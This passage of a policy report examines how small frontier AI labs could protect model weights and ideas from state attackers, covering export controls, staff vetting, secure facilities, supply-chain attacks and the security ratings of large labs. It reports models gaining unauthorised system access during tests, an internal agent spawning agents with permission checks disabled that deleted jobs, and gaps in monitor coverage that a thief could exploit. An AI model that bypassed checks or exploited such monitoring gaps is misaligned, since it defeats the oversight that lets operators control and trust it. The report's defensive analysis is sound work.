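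The US government can suddenly cut foreign staff off from a company's models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign staff from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models.

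A similar letter could do more damage to a small lab. A lab with sixty researchers, half of them foreign, would lose thirty people from its main project while the controls lasted, and might have nobody else who could do their work. The Anthropic letter also covered every foreign destination, so similar controls on an SSI model would apply to its Tel Aviv office. A lab should decide in advance who could keep a training run going without its foreign staff.

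The letter applied to AI an old US export rule under which giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence contractors and chipmakers handle this with technology control plans, which set out who may use what and under which conditions. Just Security recommends the same for AI labs. It also says labs should log prompts and outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that isn't in any stored file.

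A vetting plan can base access on a person's conduct and connections rather than nationality. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and government lists of restricted people. It would look more closely at those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons or hacking skills, reviewing their travel, foreign business interests and contacts. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks, including continuous vetting and questions about their finances.

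This approach is preferable for security as well as legal reasons. According to intelligence professionals interviewed by Harris and Harris, China's government pressures people through relatives and property in China. It may begin by limiting a relative's medical care or career, and can go as far as imprisonment. They say it does this to some US citizens too. A rule based on citizenship would miss those people while excluding many foreigners whom nobody is pressuring. The interviewees are mostly anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens to AI researchers.

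A review of contacts can still turn into a nationality test. Export rules treat continuing contact with agents or nationals of certain countries as a possible warning sign, and a Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week has that kind of contact. Reviewers would need to ask whether anyone has tried to use the relationship. The lab will also learn more if staff can report a threat against their family without losing their jobs. Staff who expect to be dismissed have a reason to keep quiet, which makes the threat more effective.

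Even with a good plan, a lab still needs licences. Each application covers one person, and the lab has to keep that person away from the controlled work while the government decides. Some licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries but not Chinese nationals. For technology under the stricter rules on military goods, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a lab may have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests. A large company can usually assign someone else, but a startup may have only one or two people who know how to run such a test.

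### Ideas that staff carry with them

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are harder to protect than weights, partly because employees need them to do their jobs and partly because some can be explained quickly. Harris and Harris say an expert could pass on a secret worth billions of dollars in a ten-minute conversation. They also say they were hearing about labs' private training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers.

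Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They give the example of the attention mechanism central to modern language models, a compact but transformative idea that someone could have overheard in a phone call. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, because nobody can memorise it. How long an insight needs protection depends on how soon others will discover it independently, which may take weeks or years.

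One study identified 44 ways to steal insights, six of which apply only to insights. These six include coaxing information out of staff in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The twenty experts consulted for the study gave human intelligence gathering the highest priority and thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees. The group was small, but its members agreed overwhelmingly that insiders are important.

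The researchers defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as the weight security levels. These levels apply in addition to weight protection, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to develop the model.

| Level | Main additions for staff |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Almost nothing beyond the basic protections for weights |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; security training; set procedures for people who leave |
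| ISL3 | Formal compartments with separate confidentiality agreements; screening of new hires; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Two people present for the most sensitive insights; limits on foreign travel; reporting of relationships; compulsory holidays; remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work on protected insights; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site |

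Compulsory holidays may reveal a fraud or hidden data transfer that one person has kept going, because someone else has to take over their work. A small lab may not have another employee who can do the job.

Compartments, which limit each person to part of the research, are the main defence. As an invented example, suppose each person who knows an idea has a 0.5% chance of leaking it each month. The lab would have a 55% chance of keeping the idea secret for a year if ten people knew it, but only a 3% chance if sixty did.

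Small labs find compartments hard to maintain because their researchers often work on several parts of a model and solve problems by talking to one another. A lab of sixty could form six groups of ten, but someone would still have to combine their work, and that person would know nearly everything. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartments typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strong measures are necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the cost to a particular company.

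Losing an idea would hurt a startup like SSI more than a large company, which would still have its products, customers, data and computing power. A startup that loses its only important method may have little left that a better-equipped rival lacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims to protect its weights at level 4 but its insights only at ISL2. A startup that has yet to train a valuable model may need to give its insights higher priority than that.

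A startup also can't stop people from leaving. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left in mid-2025 and joined Meta. Someone in that position can keep every promise of confidentiality and still remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge could save a new employer months of work. A lab can reduce this risk by paying people enough to stay and by telling them only what they need to know, though it can hardly restrict what a founder knows.

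SSI appears to take the risk of leaks through conversations and visitors seriously. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the company asked job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering its office. It also discouraged staff from mentioning SSI on LinkedIn. The phone rule resembles an ISL4 measure that bans outside devices from sensitive research areas. It costs almost nothing and stops visitors from using a phone to photograph a whiteboard or secretly record a meeting. But visitors can still remember what they see and hear, so the lab also has to control which rooms they enter and who talks to them.

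## Offices, data centres and suppliers

The US government has detailed rules for controlling who enters a room and what they carry. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building that meets US intelligence rules for handling secret information. It has to keep out burglars, as an ordinary office does, and also stop people from listening through the walls, picking up radio signals from the computers or planting a device during building work.

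The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bases its building requirements on these rules. It divides a lab's premises into Red Zones, where staff may work with protected models, and Black Zones, which have no network path to those models. Both can be in the same building. A startup could therefore keep recruitment, legal work and ordinary internet access in a Black Zone and build only part of its premises to the higher standard.

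### What a SCIF adds to an office

The walls are made of ordinary building materials. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) suggests three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound-absorbing material inside and sealant along the top and bottom. Builders add steel mesh or plywood if secret material stays out overnight and the surrounding building has no security of its own. Floors and ceilings have to meet the same standard as the walls.

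Each entrance to a Red Zone has two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone following an authorised person through. Motion detectors cover the room inside. If the alarm goes off, guards must arrive within five minutes where secret material is left out, or fifteen where staff lock it in approved safes. A cluster runs all night and can't be locked in a safe, so a lab should probably plan for a five-minute response.

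The Standard also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones, and allows windows only where safety codes require them. Researchers must leave the room to phone home, join a video call or look something up online. A startup may find these restrictions harder to accept than the building work, because it competes for researchers who could work elsewhere without them.

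Shielding blocks the radio and power-line signals that could reveal an encryption key, a problem known by the US government codename TEMPEST. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) lists the usual countermeasures, including metal foil in the walls, shielded doors, filters on power lines and non-conducting sections in pipes that might otherwise carry a signal outside.

The Standard also requires shielded racks for the machines that process protected models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Ordinary SCIF construction doesn't meet the NSA specification that figure comes from, according to In Compliance Magazine, so a lab that moved into an existing SCIF would still have to buy the racks. The SL5 Task Force hasn't decided whether every lab needs the full 100 decibels.

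Distance can replace some of the shielding. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 300 metres away picks up one ten-thousandth of the power it would at 3 metres. A lab gets this reduction without special construction if it is on a large fenced site, but not if it shares a wall with another company.

### What a tenant can install

Most startups lease their offices and rent space or machines in someone else's data centre. The table shows roughly how well they could protect their weights without moving.

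| Measure | Leased city office | Shared data centre | Whose help the lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on phones and wireless devices | Yes, immediately | Yes, in a private hall | The operator's, for its technicians |
| Interlocking doors and alarms | Yes, around the lab's own rooms | Yes, around a private hall | The landlord's or operator's |
| Windowless, soundproof rooms | Yes, in the middle of a floor | Yes, in a private hall | The landlord's or operator's |
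| Shielding | Foil in new walls, shielded racks | Mainly shielded racks | The landlord's for walls, the operator's for power and cooling |
| Protected cabling | Within the lab's own floor | Within a private hall | The landlord's or operator's, for shared ducts |
| Guards within five minutes | Only with guards on site or close by | Often | A guard company's or the operator's |
| Fences and distant neighbours | No | Depends on the site | A new site, in most cities |
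| Official accreditation | Only with government sponsorship | Only with government sponsorship | The US government's |

The Standard requires hardened or alarmed conduit for all weight-enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic between buildings. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. Even a startup with offices on two floors of the same building would have to run conduit through the landlord's shafts, alongside other tenants' cables. It would do better to put all its protected work on one floor, which is easier for a team of fifty than for a company of thousands.

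A landlord's security can also count towards the lab's defences. Under the official specifications, guarded entrances and controlled lifts can justify a simpler wall or a slower alarm response, but only if the lab manages them itself or has a formal agreement about them. Identifying the building's other occupants and its neighbours is also critical under the specifications. A lab can investigate the other tenants before signing a lease, but it usually can't stop the landlord from replacing them later.

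Contracts matter even more in data centres. Harris and Harris found that operators usually base their security measures on customer contracts rather than on common best practices. They toured one site with former special forces personnel and concluded that data centres tend to guard some routes closely and neglect others. A certificate won't necessarily reveal the gaps, since the Foundation for American Innovation found that current data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against leaking signals except for classified work. A startup therefore has to write its security requirements into the contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

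Even in a private hall, tenants normally share power, cooling and fire suppression, and the Task Force hasn't settled how separate these systems need to be. A lab that can't get satisfactory answers from the operator may need its own building.

A lab that builds new space can also install shielding before the walls are closed. DAVIS Construction (2025), a builder of secure facilities, told clients that new shielding requirements were coming and would be mandatory. The company has an interest in selling this work, but leaving room for foil and filters is still sensible, because adding them later means taking finished walls apart.

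### Who certifies the building

A startup can build to SCIF rules, but it can't obtain accreditation on its own. The government assigns an accrediting official to a company that has a contract requiring access to classified information, according to Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs. The official must approve the project before construction starts. If a company builds without approval, the government has no obligation to accredit the facility, however well built it is.

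A private lab also lacks the government's specialists and intelligence. A government employee decides how much shielding a SCIF needs, and the lists that rate the technical threat in each location are classified. A startup can hire retired specialists, but they can't use current classified information for it.

The Standard gets around this by letting a lab certify itself, with its chief security officer or site security manager taking the place of the accrediting official. In a government project, the site security manager oversees the work and reports any departure from the security plan to a separate accrediting official within three business days. Under the Standard, a site security manager could approve their own work.

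Even a chief security officer who had no part in the construction would be under pressure to approve the building. If a startup had rented thousands of accelerators and couldn't use them for protected work until the building passed, the founders would be paying for idle machines every day, and they can dismiss the security officer. The Task Force itself lists as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

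A lab could reduce this conflict of interest by having its board hire an outside assessor, who would report directly to the board and receive the same fee whatever the verdict. The assessor should review the design before construction, inspect the walls while their contents are still visible, and try to break in and get a signal out once the work is finished. The assessor should also test any ready-made secure room the lab buys. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to build to SCIF standards may be inaccurate, and a self-certifying lab has no government official to catch a false claim.

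### Offices in more than one country

Every office connected to the SL5 network must meet all the requirements. SSI would have to build a second Red Zone to give its Tel Aviv staff access. It would also need enough custodians in both cities, because nobody may be in a Red Zone alone.

Official rules for SCIFs are stricter outside the United States. They require at least one extra layer of security around the SCIF, which is optional at home, and add rules on how builders buy, transport and store materials. In countries with a low or medium technical threat, trained observers watch uncleared workers from the start of SCIF construction or the installation of major utilities, whichever comes first. Where the threat is higher, they start earlier if builders are working on public or administrative areas next to the SCIF. A startup could hire its own observers, but it would have to guess which threat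 category applies.

A foreign office also gives a second government legal power over the office and its staff. The simplest solution is to keep that office off the isolated network and have its researchers work on small models or published methods. This does little harm to the lab's research if the office does supporting work, but a lot if the lab's best researchers are there. A startup with only one office can avoid this trade-off by asking new hires to move there.

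### Chips and servers

A secure room doesn't protect against equipment that arrives with a hidden weakness. Most AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and much of the electrical equipment in data centres contains Chinese parts. A compromised electrical transformer is mainly a sabotage risk, since it doesn't store or process the weights. A thief would do better to target the management processor in each server, which controls how the machine starts.

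Harris and Harris reported in 2025 that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these management chips, including those in every Nvidia DGX server. They expect Chinese intelligence to target the company, but they infer this from its importance rather than from a documented attack. The concentration is still a problem, because one successful attack on ASPEED could affect most AI labs at once.

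The Standard tells labs to list their suppliers by importance, assess them continually and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Labs should use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to examine critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. They should also check that each accelerator in a sample keeps the host computer out of protected memory and rejects unsigned firmware.

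Testing a sample of chips works well for finding a design flaw, which every chip shares, but poorly for finding tampering that affects only a few. If a lab buys 10,000 accelerators and a state has altered ten of them, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including an altered one. For a 90% chance, the lab would have to test about 2,060, and it would still need tests that can detect the alteration.

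Harris and Harris consider inspection inadequate against a state that controls large parts of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control everything from mining the minerals to installing the parts. No AI company can do that, so this standard doesn't help a startup choose between suppliers. Isolating the cluster is more useful, because a tampered chip still has to get the weights past the cap on outbound data and across the air gap, and shielded racks make it harder to use a hidden radio.

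A small lab is worse placed than a large one on hardware because it has little influence over chip designs. Even large buyers have limited bargaining power because there are few suppliers. Google can design its own chips, whereas SSI has to choose from what Google and Nvidia offer. Nvidia's investment in SSI may give it better access to Nvidia's engineers than an ordinary customer of its size, but SSI still couldn't expect Nvidia to redesign a product for it.

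The Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government obtains chips from vetted manufacturers, isn't open to private companies without government contracts. A small lab benefits from using the same products as the largest companies, whose security teams may find a common flaw first, but this doesn't protect it if an attacker tampers with its deliveries. A lab that owns only a few thousand machines can more easily inspect a large share of them, but one that rents usually can't inspect any.

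### Open-source code and development tools

Almost every AI lab relies on open-source packages, free code that anyone can download from public registries. Each package may depend on dozens of others. An attacker who takes over one package can reach everyone who installs the next version.

On 11 May 2026, an attacker did this with TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. The attacker first proposed a change to the project's code. TanStack automatically ran outsiders' proposals with some of the project's own permissions, so the attacker was able to plant files in a cache that the release system also used. When the release system next ran, it loaded those files, and the malicious code took a temporary publishing credential from the machine's memory.

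The attacker used that credential to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). One of the affected packages had more than 12 million downloads a week. Because the versions came through TanStack's real release system, they carried valid signed certificates of origin, and a lab that checked only where the code came from would have accepted them. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) called this the first documented self-spreading attack with such certificates.

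An outside researcher noticed the malicious versions of TanStack's packages within 20 minutes, according to a summary of the project's own account (Linsley, 2026, *Postmortem*). Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that the maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour and the registry removed them that evening. By then the attackers had compromised more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral.

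The attack also infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The malware got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and stole a small number of credentials, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories also contained the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine, so the company replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update their apps. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had taken customer data or intellectual property, or had used the stolen credentials.

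OpenAI had already started adding a setting to its computers that makes them refuse very new package versions. The two devices didn't have it yet, and the company says the updated configuration would have prevented the download. A startup with sixty laptops could install the same setting on all of them in a day.

A three-day waiting period would also have blocked two attacks on LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. In the first, attackers compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM used and, through it, LiteLLM. The malicious versions were available for 40 minutes, but the security company CloudSEK estimates that they exposed 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). That figure is a reconstruction of who might have been affected, not a count of confirmed victims.

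The second attack, in October, began with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. LiteLLM had removed the file but never cancelled the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the malicious version was online for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials.

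Waiting to install new code works only if other people install it first and someone notices the problem. It does little against a patient state that hides a flaw for months or delivers it to one chosen victim, as North Korean hackers did when they robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit through its supplier Safe{Wallet}. It also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to decide which updates can't wait. States also attack through public packages. Amazon has linked a surge in open-source attacks to a North Korean group (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

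A small lab is better placed than a large company to stop common, fast-moving attacks, because it can quickly apply one rule to every machine and remove software packages it doesn't need. But it is less able to defend against a carefully hidden flaw, because it has to trust most of the code it uses, while a large company can keep reviewed copies of important packages and assign engineers to rewrite the riskiest ones. AI models can help a startup review that code, but a clean result doesn't prove the code is safe. The startup's best protection is to make sure nothing stored on a laptop can open the weight enclave.

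### Contractors and outside evaluators

AI companies also give outsiders access to their models. Data-labelling firms hire people to write examples and compare a model's answers, and evaluation firms test models for dangerous abilities. Workers at these firms rarely need the weights, but they may use a model before the public can.

In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters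 off* (2026) reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no model weights and did not reach customer data or breach the company's core networks.

SiliconANGLE (2026) described what may be the same episode. It reported that members of an online forum used the credentials of a member who worked for an evaluation contractor, and that they located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. If that account is right, the attackers needed information from one supplier to exploit access through another.

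The arrangement was risky even without the flaw. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms with the biological filters off, and they had been vetted by vendors rather than by Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that reviewers would have used to look for misuse.

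A spy with an API key for an unreleased model could distill the model, though not copy its weights. A lab with no public product could therefore lose its protection against distillation through a single contractor with a key, without anyone breaking into its network.

Evaluation firms can also give models internet access by mistake. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had internet access because of a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as such tests often require. A startup can ask evaluators to work inside its own isolated network, where a similar mistake would be less likely to give a model internet access.

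Small labs can limit the security risks from services more easily than those from hardware or software, as long as they buy few services. A lab with no customers has less need to refine a model for millions of users, and it can have vendors deliver finished data without giving them access to its models. If contractors must use a model, the lab can give them a weaker one, issue keys that expire quickly, limit requests and log all use. But a startup that collects human feedback on a large scale could soon have more contractors than employees, and nobody free to supervise them.

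A lab can't avoid outside help entirely. After the TanStack attack, even OpenAI brought in a forensics firm. A startup would probably need one sooner, and the investigators would need wide access when the lab was least sure whom to trust. Before any incident, the startup should choose the firm, vet the individual investigators and agree on what they may see.

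## What the largest AI companies have achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more employees than any small frontier startup, but they can't reliably keep out state attackers either. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level at which a company should be able to stop criminals and insiders but not governments.

### The ratings and the dispute over them

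Two unnamed people familiar with the matter described the ratings to the newspaper, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the story. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the ratings apply to the companies rather than to particular models. Either company might therefore protect its best model better than its rating suggests.

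Brianna Rosen, a former official on the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper on the record that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what they would need against China. She has studied both companies' security practices, so her view carries weight, but she may have been relying on the same reviews as the unnamed sources. If so, her statement doesn't independently confirm theirs.

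Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, made a different criticism, that the companies' spending on security does not match the dangers they describe. Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Her criticism is about effort, so it could be right even if the ratings were slightly inaccurate.

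Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can see that a company serves its models to the public from several clouds but can't count the copies of the weights or check who can download them. Without that access, RAND could have set the rating too low by overlooking controls or too high by overlooking gaps.

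Anthropic could settle questions about its security by giving outside reviewers access to its internal systems. In October it gave METR, a group that evaluates AI risks, employee-level access to those systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR's task was to review AI safety, but a security reviewer could work under a similar arrangement.

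### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's published statements support the low rating. The company protects its most capable models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which belongs to its own scale and is different from RAND's similarly named SL3.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten private groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

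The last exclusion covers the insiders best placed to steal the weights, but a company at RAND's SL3 should be able to stop an insider. Anthropic was therefore not aiming for everything SL3 requires, a conclusion that rests on its own description and not on what RAND could see from outside.

Anthropic listed ten notable controls. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and allows only approved software on staff computers. Staff log in with physical security keys from approved company devices, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also keeps the weights out of unapproved storage, separates the parts of its network, rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations, and collects logs in one place to look for unusual activity.

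A startup could install most of these controls with products already on the market, and none of them needs thousands of employees. But installing them would not by itself make the startup as secure as Anthropic, because someone also has to maintain the controls and investigate what they detect.

In August, Anthropic published a second risk report, which again put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could defend against these attackers, and that it was investing heavily to be able to. The August report lists the same ten controls as the February report, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them, according to a security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In February it had marked a redaction on only one. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found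 new weaknesses or wrote more frankly in the unredacted version.

Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that it can't stop a state attacker, so the admission is strong evidence about its own security. It is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because Anthropic can't inspect their defences and its own shortfall looks more acceptable if everyone shares it. Still, any rival that had reached SL4 would have good reason to say so publicly.

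Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from more providers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as developers make distillation and other misuse of their public services harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Meanwhile, the models worth stealing have become more capable. The August report disclosed Model 2, a system that Anthropic uses only internally and describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company still protected its weights only at ASL-3, although the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

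Anthropic aims for much stronger security than it has now. It plans "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, and intends to complete significant projects by the time its models greatly accelerate AI research. It also recommends that the whole industry keep the risk from stolen weights low even if malicious insiders have a high level of access. That standard would cover people its own protections currently leave out.

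### Why money has not bought SL4

Public products are the most visible obstacle. A company that serves millions of people has to keep its models online and let a lot of data out. Attackers can also probe the products themselves. In September, participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). The programme exists to find such flaws, and breaking into a chatbot doesn't necessarily give access to its weights. But a lab without a chatbot doesn't have this problem.

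The largest companies are unlikely to take their best models offline for long. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for broad access to the most advanced hacking capabilities, with safeguards, and opposes limiting them to a few selected organisations. Defenders would benefit from that access, but to provide it OpenAI would have to keep those models connected to the outside. A startup will face the same conflict between access and isolation once it launches a product.

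Large companies also run their models in many places. In February, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, along with special versions of Claude on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work. Every place that runs a model needs a copy of its weights. If each place had an independent 2% chance per year of having them stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one of four places would be almost 8% per year.

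A startup can keep its weights in fewer places, but it may need more than one. SSI is adding Nvidia's chips to Google's, so it could end up with copies in two quite different systems unless it uses one of them only for small experiments.

Size also makes it easy to lose track of what needs protection. In its February assessment of biological risks, Anthropic overlooked its feedback contractors' access to unfiltered models. It later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted by The Next Web. Anthropic also failed to notice that models in an outside test environment had internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a large review. In August, it called the incidents resulting from that access a failure of operational security.

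In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletions. It thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

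An agent that quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

The amount of activity makes monitoring harder. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors checks 25% of potentially consequential actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal requests that involve tools. If it picks requests independently, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one in a series of 100 from the second group. These monitors are meant to detect misbehaving models rather than thieves, but a thief who controlled an employee's agent would benefit from the same gap in coverage.

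A startup has less activity to monitor and could check a much larger share of it. But the incident on the sensitive cluster involved only one employee and some forgotten instructions, and a lab of sixty people could easily make the same mistake. A small lab that relies on thousands of agents may also have almost as much to monitor as a large company, with far fewer people to investigate the alerts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that AI researchers at the company manually review about 50 suspicious sessions a week. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 25 hours, more than half of one person's working week.

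Security also slows research. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what staff can access. Mehta adds that these steps could delay new models. A company in a close race may judge that a definite delay would hurt it more than a theft that might never happen.

Large companies sometimes delay models to improve security. In late November, Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks so researchers could develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is long enough to fix particular weaknesses, but not to build an isolated facility or wait for new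 hardware.

A startup faces the same pressure to avoid delays. It is usually behind the leaders and spending its investors' money, even if it has nothing to sell and so loses no sales by waiting.

Another cause is that much of the damage from a theft would fall on people outside the company. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its own copy of the model, its staff and its customers. The public would bear most of the harm if a hostile state used the model for cyberattacks or weapons.

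Suppose a theft would cost a company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. A security programme that reduced the chance of theft by ten percentage points would be worth $500 million to the company and $5 billion to society as a whole, including the company. If the programme cost $1 billion, the company would lose money on it, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost. This is the usual economic argument for requiring companies to spend more, as Neuberger wants.

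A startup may have better incentives in one respect, because nearly all its value can lie in an unreleased model and the ideas behind it. If the same theft would cost SSI $15 billion, a little under half its valuation, the programme would be worth $1.5 billion to SSI, which should then pay the $1 billion cost. But that cost is about a seventh of the money SSI had raised by July. No company can lose more than it is worth, so even a careful startup has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

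### Could a startup overtake them?

One argument for a startup is that several of these causes come from size and success. A small lab without customers avoids those, and it can design its network to isolate the weights from the start, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rebuild systems that customers and thousands of employees use every day. Isolation is a large part of the difference between SL3 and SL4, and the part a small research lab can most easily achieve.

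The low ratings also don't prove that SL4 is out of reach. If Neuberger is right that the companies could do a lot more, the ratings reflect the security they chose to buy, not the best available. The measures that Rosen lists are well known, and a startup whose founders cared enough could adopt them without a scientific breakthrough.

However, Model 2 shows that having no customers for a model is not enough to ensure stronger protection. Anthropic had decided to use Model 2 only internally, so it did not need to put the weights on public servers and could in principle have kept them in an isolated system with much stricter access. Yet it kept them at ASL-3, despite having a large security programme and strong reasons to value the model. One likely explanation is that its researchers wanted to use Model 2 in their daily work, and a startup's researchers would want the same from their own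 best model.

The large companies also have advantages that a startup can't quickly acquire, such as round-the-clock monitoring and enough staff to separate sensitive duties. They have learned from incidents that a new lab hasn't faced. If they still can't stop a sophisticated insider, a startup with three or four security engineers probably can't either, even with a better-organized network.

A startup could therefore plausibly overtake the large companies in isolating its weights while remaining behind them in detecting intruders. Better isolation would make theft over the network harder, but the startup wouldn't reach SL4, because RAND's levels require the other defences too.

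The large companies' failures are better evidence against a startup that copies them on a smaller scale than against one that gives up public access and some research speed. The second kind is still mostly hypothetical. SSI comes closest, but unlike Anthropic, it hasn't said publicly which attackers it can't stop.

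## Defence contractors and other small firms that states have attacked

Small companies were guarding secrets from foreign states long before frontier AI labs existed. About 200,000 companies supply the US Defense Department. Roughly three-quarters are small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Many hold designs or software that China and Russia want. They must follow the government's security rules, and in return they get help that a startup without government work doesn't.

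### How a company gets permission to hold classified secrets

A company needs a facility clearance before it can work with classified information, and it can't apply on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and explain why a contract requires classified access, according to *Submitting a Sponsorship Request*, a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Two of the five most common reasons for rejection involve the lack of a real need for such access, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job site for cleared workers. An AI startup that only wanted help guarding its own weights would not meet this requirement, because it would have no contract that requires classified access.

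The company's senior managers need clearances too. Only US citizens can hold one, though a few foreigners can get limited access. A startup with a foreign chief executive would probably have to put its classified work in a separately managed subsidiary.

The agency also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company lists its foreign shareholders, directors, lenders, income and contracts on a standard form. For a small foreign shareholder, the agency may accept a board resolution that denies the shareholder access to secrets. For a foreign majority owner, it may demand a proxy agreement, under which government-approved US citizens vote the owner's shares.

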